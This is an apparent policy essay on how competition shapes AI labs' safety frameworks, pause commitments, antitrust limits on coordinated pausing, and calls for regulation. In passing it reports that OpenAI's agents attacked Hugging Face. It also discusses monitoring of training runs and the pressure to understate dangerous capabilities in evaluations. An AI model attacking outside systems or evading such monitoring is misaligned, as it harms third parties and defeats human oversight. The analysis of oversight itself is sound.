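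This has some logic, because refusing to help an attacker achieves little if another company's model will help. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It came soon after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The conditions help but leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. If its filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, filters that stopped 55% would still be more protective than the rival's. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. Another company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's lower level of protection as a reason to lower its own.

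Google DeepMind makes a related point without claiming a right to adjust. In a statement quoted by Anterola and colleagues, it says its framework effectively protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For misuse, this is close to true. If four companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 10%, an attacker will use the fifth company's model. It is much less true of other dangers. A company that stops its own agents from breaking into other people's computers prevents those break-ins even if its rivals are careless. It also isn't true of an ability that only one company's model has. Google DeepMind's argument is therefore a good reason to want common rules, but a weak reason for one company to relax all its precautions.

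Anthropic's change in February 2026 went furthest, because it removed the commitment to pause. That commitment had always had an escape clause, which had already been broadened. As Williams and Freund describe it, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

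Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

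Competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic had also found that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Karnofsky thinks the world would mostly have seen a pause based on such evidence as crying wolf. Some of the protections Anthropic had promised were also unachievable. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Better tests would have solved part of Anthropic's problem even if its rivals had behaved the same way.

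Competition made the measurement problem worse. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, to avoid a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But he worked on the policy inside the company, and his account suggests that a company with close rivals shouldn't be the only judge of whether its model has crossed a threshold.

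Williams and Freund worried that other companies would now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic press harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They still accepted the change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

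The commitments that replaced the old one have a large gap. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own as needed to contain the risk. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it promises to match their protections and to delay until it can. But if five competitors have such models and only four are careful, neither promise applies. Neither applies if Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

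### A company that did pause

Karnofsky also wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

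OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development when a model reaches the Critical level for hacking, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. When the pause ended, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure computers. The company also began monitoring far more of its training and testing. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a rival that skipped it could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays"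 to its research.

This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the testing game, since OpenAI slowed down when its closest rivals didn't have to. But it also had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI names that incident alongside the Astra result as a cause of the slowdown, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. A company in that position has to think about lawsuits and lost trust, which the simple game omits.

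The pause was also partial and lasted only two weeks. Some training of Astra continued under the new security rules, and SecureBio had only four business days before the model's release to test it for biological risks. A threshold that a company sets in advance can still change what it does when rivals are close, but a pause this short doesn't show that a company would accept a six-month delay.

### Developers outside the scheme

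Some developers won't join a common scheme or will join only parts of it. Their participation doesn't depend only on which country they're from. China's Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, while America's Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice. But Rubio-Licht expects it may be difficult to get Chinese companies to cooperate in a global effort, and no American regulator can easily make them run a test.

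Open-weight models are harder to govern because a developer can't withdraw them after release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have crossed the proposed common threshold for hacking, and anyone with its weights can copy the model and build it into automated attack tools. A scheme that covered only models offered through a company's own service would miss this risk.

Testing can reduce the overall risk even if some developers don't take part. Suppose five developers belong to a scheme and each has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, while one outsider has a 20% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the six releases a dangerous model is 38%. Better tests that reduced each member's risk to 1% would lower that chance to 24%, even if the outsider changed nothing.

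If the outsider soon releases a model with the same dangerous ability, the members' restraint only delays the danger, perhaps by a few months, judging by the recent gap in hacking ability. That is long enough for defenders to fix many software flaws if they know where to look, but far too short to prepare for a new kind of biological weapon.

Outsiders also make the scheme more expensive for its members. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most capable models against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime wouldn't have to protect their model weights from each other. The necessary security would be much cheaper if every country with a strong AI industry belonged, but a single hostile state outside the regime would keep the cost high.

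Two models of competition between great powers suggest when an outsider might cooperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind delays using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing country isn't very capable. If companies behave similarly, outsiders become more dangerous as they get closer to the lead. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping it. In an AI version, leading developers might offer a trailing developer defensive tools or safety techniques if it ran the common tests before publishing its weights. The leaders would give up little, but the offer might not be worth much to a developer that attracts customers mainly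 by having fewer restrictions.

### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to sign a contract that punishes short testing, which would be the obvious way out of the testing game. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices or limit output. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back all new models for three months, a court might well see that as limiting output.

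Safety is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. European law is somewhat more flexible and can exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, as long as the restrictions are necessary and leave enough competition.

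The companies' antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do. Agreeing on a common test is much safer than agreeing on a release date, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. A 2004 federal law also limits the damages that standards organisations face if they notify the government of their work, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Sharing the scores of unreleased models is riskier, because competitors learn about each other's products and plans. Elon Musk's suggestion that rivals test each other's models before release would raise this problem.

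*Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's proposal for what developers should do when a model fails a dangerous-capability test, identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle. In one version of the proposal, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. In others, the companies agree in advance to pause together, or let a single auditor's result decide for all of them. In the last version, the law requires the pause. A company faces little antitrust risk if it decides alone after reading a public result or if it pauses because a statute requires it. Agreements between companies are the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, but they are also what an industry would use if it wanted to act before a government did.

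Antitrust law also helps stop leading companies from using standards to shut out competitors. Three of them could write a standard that suited their own models and was too expensive for smaller rivals, or one that no open-weight developer could meet. A government could let companies cooperate on tests, incident reports and security while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. Companies can also lawfully campaign together for a law that lets a regulator penalize developers for testing too briefly. This is the safest route, because companies can't safely impose that penalty on each other.

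### When competitors ask for common rules

In the testing game, a rule that binds both developers raises each one's payoff from 2 points to 3. A company can therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest, and several did in 2026. In September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, and Musk wanted the cross-testing to include "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom between regulators.

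OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had already begun paying for this kind of monitoring, so the monitoring requirement would impose a similar cost on its competitors. This gives OpenAI a selfish reason to support the requirement, but it would still be useful.

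Companies copy each other's precautions even when no law requires it, as the spread of safety frameworks showed. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which risks to track. Some companies also built biological-weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt. It doesn't promise to delay a model until it has done so.

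The measures that have spread this way are mostly paperwork and filters, which a company can adopt without giving up much of its lead. Promises to pause have been less successful. Karnofsky likewise found in policy discussions that officials cared enormously about whether a precaution would slow the industry, and he thinks it is much easier to pass a law requiring something developers already do. Competition can therefore help spread a common test, but it is much less likely to produce an agreement to hold back a model that fails one.

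A company's call for regulation is also more convincing when the rule would burden that company. OpenAI gives up fairly little by supporting the FRONTIER Act, because the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Demis Hassabis's plan would burden his own company more, since Google's models would eventually have to pass the common tests too.
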